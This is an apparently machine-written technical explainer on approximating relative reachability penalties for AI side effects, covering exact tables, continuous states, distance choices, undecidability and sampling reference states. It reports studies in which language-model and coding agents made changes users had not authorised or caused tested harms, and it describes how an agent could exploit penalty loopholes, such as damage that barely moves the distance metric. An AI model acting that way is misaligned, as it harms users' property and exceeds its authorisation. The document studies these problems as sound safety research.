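# Approximating State Reachability for Side-Effect Penalties in Large and Continuous Environments

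## What a reachability penalty computes and why enumeration fails

A reachability penalty discourages an artificial agent from causing side effects, which are changes to its environment that its task did not require. The designer subtracts the penalty from the agent's reward, and the penalty grows as the agent's actions make more states of the environment unreachable. For example, a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room is penalized because it can never again reach a state in which the vase is whole. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) developed a version called relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Computing it exactly requires measuring how easily the agent can get from each state to every other state. This is feasible for a grid world, a toy environment made of a small number of squares, but for very few more complex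 environments.

The penalty addresses a difficulty in specifying objectives. A designer can usually state what an agent should achieve, but listing everything it should leave alone is much harder because the list is open-ended. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) relates this to the frame problem of classical AI, the problem of how to specify everything an action does not change.

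Krakovna and colleagues chose to penalize irreversible actions rather than ban them, because some tasks require such actions. An agent told to make an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking them. If a vase stands on an agent's shortest path from A to B, the penalty for breaking it outweighs the few steps saved by walking through it, so the agent goes around.

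Current systems still cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks to 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs. Among runs that met the user's goal, the share was 12.8%. Much of this comes from ambiguous requests, where any change made before asking a clarifying question counted as a violation. Without them the share is 4.1%. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that frontier coding agents completed 95% of their tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for. They had selected tasks on which weaker agents had already caused damage, so the 37% does not indicate how agents perform in ordinary use. Neither study tried a reachability penalty. Research on this family of penalties continues. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable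 Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary reward functions.

### Reachability

This section uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, including the agent. At each step the agent takes an action and the environment moves to a new state; p(z | x, a) is the probability of moving to state z after taking action a in state x. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A value function gives the expected total reward from a state under a policy, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

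Suppose a wheeled robot is in a 10 m by 10 m room that contains a vase. The state consists of the robot's position and heading, the vase's position, and whether the vase is whole. The robot can roll forward, turn, or do nothing for a step (a no-op). Its task is to reach the far wall quickly, and the vase stands on the straight path to that wall.

The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the value function of a very simple task, with a reward of 1 for arriving at y and 0 otherwise. Let N be the number of steps that a policy takes to get from x to y. Then

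R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where E stands for the expected value, since N may depend on chance. R is 1 if the agent is already in y, and 0 if no policy ever gets there. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state a hundred steps away about 0.37. If the designer sets γ to exactly 1, time drops out and R becomes the highest probability with which the agent can get to y at all.

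Victoria Krakovna explained the difference discounting makes in an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), using the example of a broken vase. Without discounting, the agent gets no penalty for breaking a vase that can certainly be mended. With discounting, it still gets some penalty, because the states with a whole vase are now further away than if it had gone around the vase.

The same quantity has a recursive form, which is the starting point for most ways of computing or learning it:

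R(y; y) = 1

R(x; y) = γ · max over actions a of Σ_z p(z | x, a) · R(z; y), for x ≠ y

The agent takes the action after which y is, on average, easiest to reach, and the step multiplies reachability by γ.

### From reachability to a penalty

Reachability alone does not distinguish the agent's effects from other changes, so the method also needs a baseline state, which is the state the environment would be in if the agent had followed a default course such as doing nothing. One of the grid worlds in the 2018 paper has a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt, with a customer waiting at the end. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, no state with that dish on the belt is reachable. The same is true in the baseline state, so the method does not penalize the agent for it.

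Write s for the current state, b for the baseline state and |S| for the number of states. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over every state y of the environment. The maximum with 0 means that only losses count, so a gain in one state cannot cancel a loss in another. The agent receives r − β · d(s; b) at each step, where r is the task reward and β sets the weight of the penalty.

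Suppose the vase in the robot's room cannot move and is either whole or broken, so half of all states have a whole vase. Without discounting, breaking the vase raises d from 0 to 1/2, and the detour is better when β/2 exceeds the extra reward from taking the shortcut.

Nobody has a principled way of choosing β. On AXRP, Krakovna advised starting with a value so high that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent begins to act, in the hope that a wide range of values yields useful and careful behaviour. She had seen such a range in one grid world and did not know whether it would exist elsewhere. The 2018 experiments tested eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure encoding the designer's true preferences. That is legitimate in a test of the idea, but outside a test the designer has no such measure.

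Averaging over all states takes a lot of computation. A simpler measure penalizes the agent only for making the baseline state hard to reach. Krakovna and colleagues tested this measure on a puzzle in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, while a slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Both pushes make the starting arrangement unreachable because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The simpler measure therefore gave both the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent took the short path. Relative reachability penalized the corner push more, since a box in a corner rules out every state with the box elsewhere, and the agent took the longer path. On a scale from 0 for the corner path to 1 for the safe path, relative reachability scored close to 1 and the simpler measure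 scored 0 with every baseline tested. An approximation that omits most states must still penalize the agent more when it loses access to more of the state space.

### Two vases, four states

The appendix of the 2018 paper contains an example small enough to work by hand. The environment has two vases, each either intact or broken, which gives four states. The agent can break either vase, and nothing can repair them. Each row of the table shows how reachable the four states are from the state named on the left.

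| From | None broken | Only vase 1 broken | Only vase 2 broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None broken | 1 | γ | γ | γ² |
| Only vase 1 broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | γ |
| Only vase 2 broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | γ |
| Both broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent has broken vase 1, and both vases are whole in the baseline state. The penalty subtracts the second row from the first, entry by entry, and keeps the positive results. The state with no vase broken contributes 1 − 0 = 1. The state with only vase 1 broken contributes nothing, because the agent is already there and γ − 1 is negative. The state with only vase 2 broken contributes γ − 0 = γ. The state with both broken contributes nothing, because γ² − γ is negative. Dividing the total, 1 + γ, by the four states gives a penalty of (1 + γ)/4, or 0.4975 for γ = 0.99. Without discounting, the penalty is 1/2.

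If the agent had broken both vases, the same calculation without discounting would give a penalty of 3/4. This penalty increases with the damage, whereas the simpler measure would be 1 in both cases.

Now suppose that in the baseline state only vase 2 is broken, perhaps because it was about to fall anyway, while the agent has saved vase 2 and broken vase 1. Two states are reachable from each of these states, so comparing only the number of reachable states would show no loss. Comparing reachability state by state gives a penalty of 1/4, because the state with only vase 2 broken is reachable from the baseline but not from the agent's current state.

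### Filling the table from experience

The agent in the 2018 experiments did not solve the recursive equation. It built up R from the transitions it met, in a table with a row and a column for every state:

1. Set R(x; x) to 1 for every state x and all other entries to 0, so that at the outset each state reaches only itself.
2. Let the agent take a step, from some state u to a state v.
3. For every x that can reach u, and every y that v can reach, work out the value of the route from x to u, across to v and on to y. This is R(x; u) · γ · R(v; y). Where it exceeds the present entry R(x; y), replace that entry.
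4. Find the baseline state, compare its row with the row of the current state, and charge the agent β times the average loss.

The third step is a shortest-path update. A single new transition can join two long chains of earlier ones, so information spreads through the table quickly. In the two-vase world, when the agent breaks vase 1, the update sets one entry to γ. When the agent then breaks vase 2, the update sets the entry for reaching "both broken" from "only vase 1 broken" to γ, and the entry for reaching it from "none broken" to γ², although no single action breaks both vases.

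After this one episode, the table holds seven of the nine entries that should be above zero. The two missing entries are the routes into and out of the state with only vase 2 broken, which the agent has never visited. If the agent starts again and breaks vase 1, the penalty is 1/4, about half its true value. It is too low because the baseline row has no entry for reaching the unvisited state, so losing access to that state adds nothing to the penalty.

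Gaps in the row of the current state have the opposite effect. When the robot rolls onto a square for the first time, the row for its new state contains a single 1, and everything reachable from the baseline state appears lost until the robot rolls back. Krakovna and colleagues let their agent explore at a decreasing rate for 9,000 episodes, then had it follow its learned policy for the last 1,000. That much exploration leaves few gaps in a world of a few squares.

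The agent must also cause damage to learn how damage affects reachability. This is harmless in a simulator that resets after each episode. Schimpf and Fluri object in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that other settings leave two poor options: the agent can learn reachability in the real world, with no protection against side effects while it learns, or in a training environment that may differ from the real one. They ran no experiments to test this objection, but it applies to any method that learns R from experience.

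The update also assumes a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. Suppose the robot can try to glue the broken vase, but this works only one time in ten and a failed attempt ruins the vase for good. If the repair takes one step, the true reachability of the mended state is 0.1 · γ, or about 0.1. After one success, the table holds γ, about 0.99, and the update never lowers an entry, so breaking the vase then carries almost no penalty. This error always overstates how easily the agent can reach a state by a route it has seen work once.

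Finding the baseline state also requires a model of what happens when the agent does nothing. The 2018 experiments used a perfect model, and learning one was left to later work. The model is trivial in the robot's room if nothing else moves, but it becomes demanding when people or other machines are around. Sometimes doing nothing is not a sensible default. In a car on a winding road, for example, doing nothing leads to a crash, so an agent that spills coffee in the car receives no penalty because the crash would have spilled it too.

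All of this assumes that the agent can observe the full state, which Schimpf and Fluri count among the main obstacles to practical use. A robot whose camera points away from the vase cannot tell whether the vase is broken, so it does not know which row of the table to read.

### The number of pairs

Even with perfect observation and a perfect model, a reachability table becomes too large for any computer to store as the number of objects grows. An environment with n objects, each with k possible positions, has k^n states, and the table needs an entry for each of the k^(2n) ordered pairs of states. The sizes below are for a 10-by-10 grid, so k = 100, with four bytes per entry.

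| Objects | States | Pairs | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 40 kilobytes |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 million | 400 megabytes |
| 3 | 1 million | 1 trillion | 4 terabytes |
| 4 | 100 million | 10^16 | 40 petabytes |

Each additional object multiplies the memory by 10,000. The problem is worse in the robot's room, because one-metre squares are too coarse to distinguish a collision from a near miss. Squares of 10 cm give 10,000 positions. With eight headings for the robot and a fixed vase that is either whole or broken, there are 160,000 states and about 26 billion pairs, which take about 100 gigabytes and are still feasible to store on a large machine. If the robot can also push the vase around, whole or in pieces, there are 1.6 billion states and about 2.6 × 10^18 pairs, which would take ten exabytes. Halving the width of the squares would then multiply the number of pairs by 256.

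Storing less does not help much. In a world where most actions are reversible, most entries are above zero, so leaving out the zeros saves little. The penalty at any one step needs only the rows for the current state and the baseline state, which a program with a model of the environment could compute on demand, but each row still has k^n entries. Visiting every state also takes too long. At one new state per second, the robot with the movable vase would need about fifty years to be in every state once, even if someone replaced the vase whenever it broke.

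Krakovna and colleagues called the exact form of their penalty "not tractable for environments more complex than gridworlds". Krakovna (2018), writing for a general audience in *AI Safety*, added that the agent does not know all the states when training begins, and that the default outcome can be hard to define and simulate. The proposed remedy in both sources is to check reachability for a set of representative states instead of every state. Two years later, Krakovna and colleagues reported that the exact version of a closely related penalty ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. In 2021, Krakovna told AXRP that the basic test in a more realistic setting, where an agent has to cross a room with vases in it, had not yet been done.

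Dividing the robot's room into squares is a simplification. The robot's real position varies continuously, and it will practically never return to exactly the same coordinates. If a table had a row for each exact position, the robot would visit each state only once, and the shortest-path update would have no earlier route to join to a new one.

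## Defining "reaching a state" in a continuous environment

A real robot's wheels slip, so suppose each move ends at a random spot, with an error of about 5 cm (one standard deviation) in each direction. The chance that the robot ever stops at one exact point is zero, however many moves it makes. The number of steps N needed to reach that point is then infinite with probability 1, so E[γ^N] is 0 and R(x; y) is 0 for any two different states. The relative reachability penalty averages differences between these zeros, so it is 0 whether the robot drives around the vase or through it.

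The vase has only two conditions, whole or broken, but this doesn't help because a target state also includes the robot's continuous position. The simpler measure, which penalizes the agent for making the baseline state hard to reach, fails in the opposite way because it rises to its maximum of 1 as soon as the robot moves.

Removing the noise is not enough, because a robot that can only roll exactly 10 cm or turn exactly 45 degrees can reach infinitely many points that together cover none of the floor's area. Rounding does not help much either. If a computer stores positions to the nearest micrometre, the number of states is finite, but each attempt hits the right position with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. With γ = 0.99 and a new attempt at every step, reachability is about 6 × 10⁻⁹.

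### Tolerance regions

The most direct repair is to count the target as reached when the agent gets close enough. This takes a distance δ between states and a tolerance ε:

N_ε = the first step at which δ(current state, y) ≤ ε

R_ε(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^(N_ε)]

The recursive form survives with an integral in place of the sum. R_ε(x; y) is 1 if x is already within ε of y, and otherwise

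R_ε(x; y) = γ · max over actions a of ∫ p(z | x, a) · R_ε(z; y) dz

where p is now a probability density. The penalty can no longer divide by the number of states, so it becomes an average over targets drawn from some distribution that the designer picks.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the robot is right beside its target and can try again at every step. The target's reachability is about 0.99 with a tolerance of 10 cm, but about 0.02 with a tolerance of 1 mm, because only one attempt in 5,000 lands within 1 mm.

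A larger ε can only raise R_ε, so a tolerance always overstates how well the agent can reach the target itself. The penalty can still be too high or too low, because it depends on the difference between two such values. If the tolerance is so wide that a room with a broken vase lies within ε of the same room with the vase intact, the agent receives no penalty for breaking the vase and takes the shortcut.

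If the tolerance is too tight, the robot is penalized for harmless changes. Suppose the robot brushes the vase, shifts it by 2 mm, and has no arm to put it back. With a tolerance of 1 mm, it can no longer reach any target state in which the vase stands whole in its original place, just as if it had smashed the vase. Raising the penalty weight β does not help, because it raises the penalties for nudging and smashing equally. Worse, once the robot has nudged the vase, those targets give it no further reason to protect the vase, because they are already unreachable. With a tolerance of 1 cm, the nudge incurs no penalty.

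Krakovna mentioned on AXRP that the method can also consider the reachability of sets of states, so the region need not be a ball around a point. One such set might be "the vase is whole and somewhere in the room". Moving the vase any distance within the room then makes no difference, as long as it stays whole. But someone has to think of the vase beforehand, which a reachability penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

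### Similarity instead of arrival

In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a version for large state spaces that has no sharp edge. The agent receives a reward of e^(−δ) at every step, where δ is its present distance from the target. This reward is 1 at the target, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.05 at a distance of 3. Similarity-based reachability is the best discounted total:

R_δ(x; y) = max over policies of Σ_t (1 − γ) · γ^t · E[e^(−δ(s_t, y))]

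where s_t is the state after t steps. The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. The undiscounted version is the highest expected similarity that the agent can settle at in the long run:

R_δ(x; y) = max over policies of lim (t → ∞) E[e^(−δ(s_t, y))]

Krakovna and colleagues proved that the discounted version approaches the undiscounted one as γ approaches 1, provided the limits exist. They also showed that the exact definition is a special case. If δ is 0 for identical states and infinite for all others, the agent earns 0 at each step until it arrives and 1 at each step from then on. Arrival after N steps is worth (1 − γ) · (γ^N + γ^(N+1) + …) = γ^N, as before.

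That proof assumes that the agent stays at the target once it gets there, but often it cannot. A dish on a moving conveyor belt is at any given spot for a single step, which contributes (1 − γ) · γ^N. With γ = 0.99, this is a hundredth of what the exact definition gives. States that the agent can only pass through therefore count for very little, which makes the penalty for losing access to them too low in environments where things keep moving.

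The experiments in the 2018 paper all used exact states, so they offer no evidence on how similarity-based reachability behaves in practice.

### Choosing the distance

The result now depends on the choice of δ. In the earlier example of the robot and the fixed vase, without discounting, let δ be the distance in metres between the robot's positions in two states, plus some amount if the vase is whole in one and broken in the other. After breaking the vase, the robot can still drive to the position specified by a whole-vase target, but the resulting state is still that amount away from the target.

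If breaking the vase adds 1 to δ, the best similarity the robot can achieve falls from 1 to e^(−1) ≈ 0.37, a loss of 0.63. If δ is instead an average over 100 features of the room, including the vase's condition, the break adds only 0.01. The best similarity is then 0.99 and the loss is 0.01.

The table shows the behaviour that results from these figures. The vase is unbroken in half of all targets, and w is the extra reward for taking the shortcut.

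| Breaking the vase adds to δ | Best similarity to a whole-vase target | Loss for that target | Penalty d | β needed for the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity (exact definition) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2w |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.50 | 2w |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 3.2w |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 200w |

A designer might respond to the last row by multiplying β or δ by 100. Multiplying δ brings back the original problem. A robot that stops 6 cm from its target has a similarity of 0.94 when δ is in metres, and 0.002 after the multiplication.

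A larger β doesn't change the ranking of outcomes, which may be wrong. Suppose the robot's wheels leave faint permanent tracks on the carpet, and each track changes some of the 100 features by 0.1. The direct path changes 15 features this way and breaks the vase, which adds (1.5 + 1)/100 = 0.025 to δ. The detour is longer and changes 30 features, which adds 0.03. If the target state has a whole vase and a clean carpet, the robot loses less reachability by driving through the vase. No tolerance corrects this either, since any region small enough to exclude the broken vase also excludes the longer tracks. An agent trained on such a penalty would learn to cause the kinds of damage that add little to δ.

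### The density of future states

A probability density avoids the zeros without using a distance. The chance of stopping at an exact point is zero, but the chance per square metre around that point usually is not. For a given policy, let p_t(y | x) be the density at y of the agent's state t steps after x, and define

p_γ(y | x) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · p_t(y | x)

If the episode ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, then p_γ is the density of the state in which it ends. The reachability of y becomes the highest density at y that any policy can achieve. Algorithms developed for goal-reaching agents can learn such densities from experience.

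For a single policy there is a simple link to the similarity-based version:

Σ_t (1 − γ) · γ^t · E[e^(−δ(s_t, y))] = ∫ p_γ(z | x) · e^(−δ(z, y)) dz

The similarity score is the density smoothed using the distance. Without smoothing, once the vase is broken, the density is exactly 0 at every target state where the vase is whole, so the designer does not have to decide how far apart "whole" and "broken" are.

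The density has a different weakness in its scale. It can exceed 1, and it depends on units, so the same density is 10,000 times smaller per square centimetre than per square metre. It is also highest where the agent has the finest control. Suppose the robot's error is 5 cm on carpet and 5 mm on a smooth floor. The density at the point it aims for is about 64 per square metre on the carpet and 6,400 on the smooth floor. If the penalty subtracts densities, losing access to a spot on the smooth floor weighs a hundred times as much as losing access to one on the carpet, though it isn't a hundred times as important. Dividing the density from the current state by the density from the baseline state removes both the units and the imbalance, but the result is no longer the relative reachability penalty.

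A density may also not exist. If the robot can stand perfectly still, it has a positive probability of being at its exact starting point, where the density is infinite. The formula then needs added noise or a special rule for that point.

### The dispute over distance

Alexander Turner (TurnTrout), who proposed attainable utility preservation, has objected that relative reachability cannot be scaled up without solving hard problems about how to describe the world, because it needs both a sensible representation of states and a perfect distance metric. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) goes further, arguing that how big a deal an event is depends on how it affects someone's ability to get what they want, not on how much it changes the world. For example, jumbling stars that nobody will ever visit would change the world enormously but matter to no one.

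The carpet example supports Turner on the metric, but attainable utility preservation may not escape the problem. Similarity-based reachability is, up to a constant factor, the value of a reward function that gives e^(−δ) for being near y. Turner's method could use a set of such rewards, one for each target, as its auxiliary rewards. Someone who cannot say which distance is right will have similar trouble saying which rewards are right. Krakovna made this point about randomly chosen reward functions, which she expected to depend mostly on things like the arrangement of air molecules. Turner replied that his real-world version scores the agent's observations rather than the state of the world, so the air alone would not affect it. The designer of that version must then choose which observations to reward instead of which states to distinguish.

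Krakovna shares this worry and has ranked it first among her concerns about all such measures. In the real world, details that people do not care about, such as heat, air currents and the positions of molecules, far outnumber those they do care about. Every movement of the robot stirs the air irreversibly. If the definition of a state includes the air, driving carefully around the vase and driving through it both leave the robot unable to reach nearly all the states it could have reached by standing still.

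Her partial answer is to make the agent's perception coarser. An agent that cannot see air molecules treats all arrangements of them as the same state, much as people do. But some things that are hard to perceive still matter. An agent with only human senses could fill a room with a poisonous gas it doesn't detect and receive no penalty.

By 2021 she had turned this into a rule. She said on AXRP that the representation should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that affects what humans want. If people prefer green vases to red ones, it has to include the vase's color, but it can leave out the exact position of each molecule. She hoped that an agent trained on household tasks would learn suitable features by itself, but had not yet tried to build one.

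The rule builds human preferences into the definition of a state. Krakovna accepts this and thinks a useful measure of side effects probably cannot be neutral about values. She cites Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but the spill is a loss if the water was special. The two spills may look identical, so δ can distinguish them only if it is designed with knowledge of what people value. This raises the question of why the agent should not simply learn human preferences, without a penalty. Krakovna was unsure whether the penalty is easier to get right, but she thought a separate term for low impact might make the agent's reward easier to interpret.

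### Limits on guarantees

Even with an agreed distance and tolerance, no algorithm can compute, or even approximate, reachability in every continuous environment. In *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes*, Grover, Křetínský and colleagues (2020) study the highest probability of ever entering a target set, which could be a tolerance region, and note that even approximating this probability is undecidable in general.

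The reason is that a real number has infinitely many digits and can therefore store the entire memory of a computer. One can design an environment in which each step carries out one step of a program on those digits, and the target set contains the states in which the program has stopped. The probability of reaching the target is then 1 if the program stops and 0 if it runs forever. An estimate with an error below one half would be enough to determine whether the program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

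A room with a vase in it is not built to run programs on the hundredth decimal place of the robot's position, so this result does not rule out good estimates there. It does mean that any guarantee has to rest on assumptions about the environment. Grover and colleagues set out to find the weakest ones that work:

- The algorithm can measure distances between states and between actions, check whether a state is in the target set, and approximate both the best action and the expected result of an action as closely as it likes.
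- It samples states and actions so that it eventually tries something close to every relevant possibility.
- Reachability changes gradually with the starting state and action, and the designer knows a limit C on how fast it changes (a Lipschitz constant).
- Whatever the agent does, it ends up either in the target set or in a known set of dead ends from which the target is out of reach.

Under these conditions, the algorithm maintains a lower and an upper bound on reachability, and the difference between them shrinks towards zero. The lower bound does not need the condition about dead ends. The algorithm uses the constant C to extend bounds at one state to nearby states. For example, if reachability is at least 0.9 at some point and C is 0.5 per metre, it is at least 0.8 at any point within 20 cm. Without a known C, we can't infer anything about reachability between finitely many samples,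 since it could drop to zero and recover between any two.

Discounting handles the dead ends, because it has the same effect as a probability of 1 − γ of falling into one at every step. The requirement of gradual change is harder to meet. Grover and colleagues give the example of a robot near a cliff, where one small step to the side reduces the chance of reaching the goal to zero. Similarly, when a robot is rolling quickly towards a vase, the reachability of every state with an intact vase drops sharply once the robot can no longer stop in time. Side-effect penalties are meant to detect such drops.

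One could treat the edge as a very steep slope, but this would require many more samples. When C is 0.5 per metre, extending values from a grid of samples 20 cm apart produces an error below 0.1, and a 10 m by 10 m floor needs about 2,500 samples. If reachability falls from 1 to 0 within a millimetre, C is 1,000 per metre, so the spacing must shrink to 0.1 mm to keep the error below the same limit, and the floor needs 10 billion samples. Grover and colleagues propose instead dividing the states into regions along the known edges and requiring gradual change only within each region. To use this approach for a side-effect penalty, the designer must already know where the irreversible damage happens.

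Where the conditions hold, the bounds on reachability also give bounds on the penalty. If the reachability of y is between 0.90 and 0.92 from the baseline state and between 0.50 and 0.52 from the current state, the loss for y is between 0.38 and 0.42, and a cautious designer can use 0.42. Grover and colleagues tested a prototype on navigation problems in one and two dimensions and did not aim for speed. A penalty would need a separate calculation for each target, and a continuous room has infinitely many targets.

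## Choosing the reference states

A designer who cannot check every target can check a sample of them, much as a pollster estimates a country's opinion from a thousand interviews. Let F be the distribution of targets over which the penalty should average. The designer draws K reference states y_1, …, y_K from F and computes

d̂(s; b) = (1/K) · Σ_k max(R(b; y_k) − R(s; y_k), 0)

This takes two reachability values per reference state, or 200 for K = 100, compared with 3.2 billion for the exact penalty for the robot with the movable vase. Suppose for now that R is exact. Then the average of d̂ over many samples equals the true penalty d, because each term uses the same reference state for both s and b, and the formula discards gains before averaging.

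Krakovna and colleagues used this kind of estimate in their 2020 experiments. They rewarded their agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, each of which was to reach some goal state. In deterministic environments, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They estimated the reward from ten goal states drawn uniformly at random from all states.

### How many draws

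Suppose a side effect permanently cuts off 5% of the targets in F, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.05. Ten draws miss all of these targets with probability 0.95^10 = 0.60, and the agent then receives no penalty. With probability 0.32, exactly one draw hits, and the estimate is 0.1, twice the true value. The estimate is correct on average, but no single sample of ten can give 0.05 because each estimate is a multiple of 0.1.

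| Draws | Chance of missing a 5% loss | Chance of missing a 1% loss | Chance of missing a 0.1% loss | Error margin (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻²² | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The last column comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to independent draws whose values lie between 0 and 1:

P(|d̂ − d| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Kε²)

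Keeping the error below 0.05 with 95% probability takes 738 draws, and keeping it below 0.005 takes a hundred times as many. The bound does not depend on the number of states. In a room with many vases, each vase is whole in half of all states, so the probability that none of ten drawn states has a particular vase whole is 1 in 1,024.

A small sample of reference states can miss further side effects when the task itself requires irreversible steps. Suppose an agent has to break three eggs for an omelette and then passes a vase, and each of the four objects is whole in half of all states. Breaking the eggs makes 7/8 of the states unreachable. Breaking the vase would make another 1/16 unreachable, the states with three broken eggs and a whole vase. With probability (15/16)^10 = 0.52, a sample of ten reference states includes none of these, and the penalty then gives the agent no further reason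 to protect the vase. Relative reachability was meant to prevent this problem, and it does when computed exactly.

### Uniform draws

In a simulator, the designer can put the robot and every object in random positions and record the resulting state. States sampled this way do not depend on the agent's past actions, and the error bounds above apply to them directly.

Outside a simulator, nobody has a list of the valid states. If a robot sees through a camera, its states are images, and random pixels almost never form a picture of the room. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, therefore used uniform draws only to score their trained agents, and noted that even this is practical only in simulation.

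Invalid targets weaken the penalty because the agent cannot reach them from the current state or the baseline state, so each contributes 0. If only one draw in a hundred is a possible state, the penalty is a hundred times too small. A larger β restores its size, but the designer still needs a hundred times as many draws for the same chance of catching a side effect. The same applies to real states that the agent cannot reach from the start, such as those in a locked room.

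### Visited states and coverage bias

Many learning agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience they train on. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) draws states for planning from this buffer, since the alternative would be to generate photorealistic images. Krakovna and colleagues also used a store of 100 visited states when they replaced exact values with learned ones. Every state in such a store is real, since the agent has reached it at least once.

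However, the store overrepresents states the agent visits often. Suppose a storeroom makes up a quarter of the robot's floor space, and the robot topples a shelf that permanently blocks the storeroom door. If the reference states are drawn uniformly, the penalty is 0.25. If only 10 of the 10,000 states in the store are from the storeroom, the penalty is 0.001. If the robot has never been in there, it is 0. Drawing more states from the store brings the estimate closer to 0.001 or 0, not to 0.25.

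This coverage bias is separate from sampling error. Let q be the distribution of states in the store. The penalties under q and F differ by at most the total variation distance between q and F, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of states. The storeroom alone makes that distance at least 0.249. The total error is at most this distance plus the sampling margin, and only the margin shrinks as K grows. The bias can also make the penalty too high. If nearly all stored states are from one corridor, the penalty for blocking that corridor is far larger than its share of the floor justifies.

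Pong and colleagues found that such habits can be strong. In a four-room environment, an agent that sampled its goals uniformly from past experience mostly chose goals near its starting point. In simulated robot tasks, the goals of an agent trained this way always showed the door closed, and often showed the puck it was meant to push still in its starting position. If those goals served as reference states, an agent that jammed the door shut would receive no penalty, since it could still reach all of them.

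Later exploration methods have not removed the problem. *ViSA* (2026) still describes sample bias from the agent's own exploration as common and rarely visited states as hard to collect. Two stores that reach the same distant rooms can still weight them differently. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) reports that its method put more of the store near the starting states and in bottlenecks, while a rival method spread it more evenly.

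A designer can correct the weights of states in the store. Pong and colleagues weight each state by its estimated density raised to a power α between −1 and 0. With α = −1 and an exact density, the weighted sample is uniform over the states the agent can visit, and with α = 0 the weights have no effect. In their image-based tasks, −1 consistently did better than 0. Estimating the density can take a lot of computation, but *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) uses a substitute that takes little. It stores with each state the number of its neighbours within a fixed radius, and updates these counts whenever a new state arrives. The weight of a state is 1 divided by its count.

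Both groups wanted better goals for exploration, and a penalty would rely more heavily on the weights. In the storeroom example, ten records would have to account for a quarter of the average. If all ten are from just inside the door, the robot can block the back of the storeroom without being penalized. Weighting cannot help with a state that was never recorded, and the proof that *Skew-Fit* approaches a uniform distribution assumes that every state has some chance of being visited.

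### Landmarks and generated states

Instead of reweighting, the designer can pick stored states that are far apart. Farthest-point selection starts with a random state from a large pool, then repeatedly adds the state farthest from its nearest chosen state. The ten storeroom records lie metres away from the rest, so the procedure picks one early, however rare they are.

*Mapping State Space using Landmarks for Universal Goal Reaching* (Huang, Liu and Su, 2019) used such landmarks to plan routes for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot reached the far side much more often than with landmarks drawn uniformly from the store. The procedure tends to pick states at the edge of the explored region, which helps exploration but gives the edge too much weight in an average. Hoeffding's bound also does not apply, because the landmarks are not independent draws. The designer could weight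 each landmark by the number of stored states closest to it, but the average would then again depend on how often each region appears in the store.

The choice of distance also affects which states the procedure picks. Suppose distance is measured in metres, and an open cupboard adds only 0.01 to it. The procedure then treats the few stored states with an open cupboard as near-duplicates of others, and is sure to pick one only when the landmarks are about 1 cm apart. In a 10 m by 10 m room, that requires roughly a million landmarks. Huang and colleagues also allow distances based on the agent's estimate of how long a trip takes. Such a distance puts similar-looking states far apart when getting from one to the other is slow or impossible, as it is from a broken vase to a whole one.

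Landmarks also become less useful as the number of objects grows. Halving the gaps between landmarks takes 4 times as many of them for a robot on a floor, and 16 times as many if the robot can also push a vase around. Huang and colleagues found that their landmarks could not represent the visited states well in some environments with many independent dimensions. Random draws avoid this problem because they are only used to estimate an average, which doesn't require a draw close to every state.

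*Landmark-Guided Subgoal Generation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a second group of landmarks, chosen because they are new to the agent. This suits exploration, where one promising goal is enough, but a side-effect penalty needs a representative sample of states. If the reference states were chosen for novelty, the penalty would mostly measure access to whatever the agent discovered last.

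A generative model, such as a neural network trained to produce images like those in the store, can supply states that the agent has never recorded. It might combine a robot position from one record with a vase position from another. It can also produce goals that match no real state, which then need filtering out. Pong and colleagues found that goals drawn from such a model and goals drawn directly from the reweighted store both worked well, so the model's main advantage for a penalty would be supplying new combinations.

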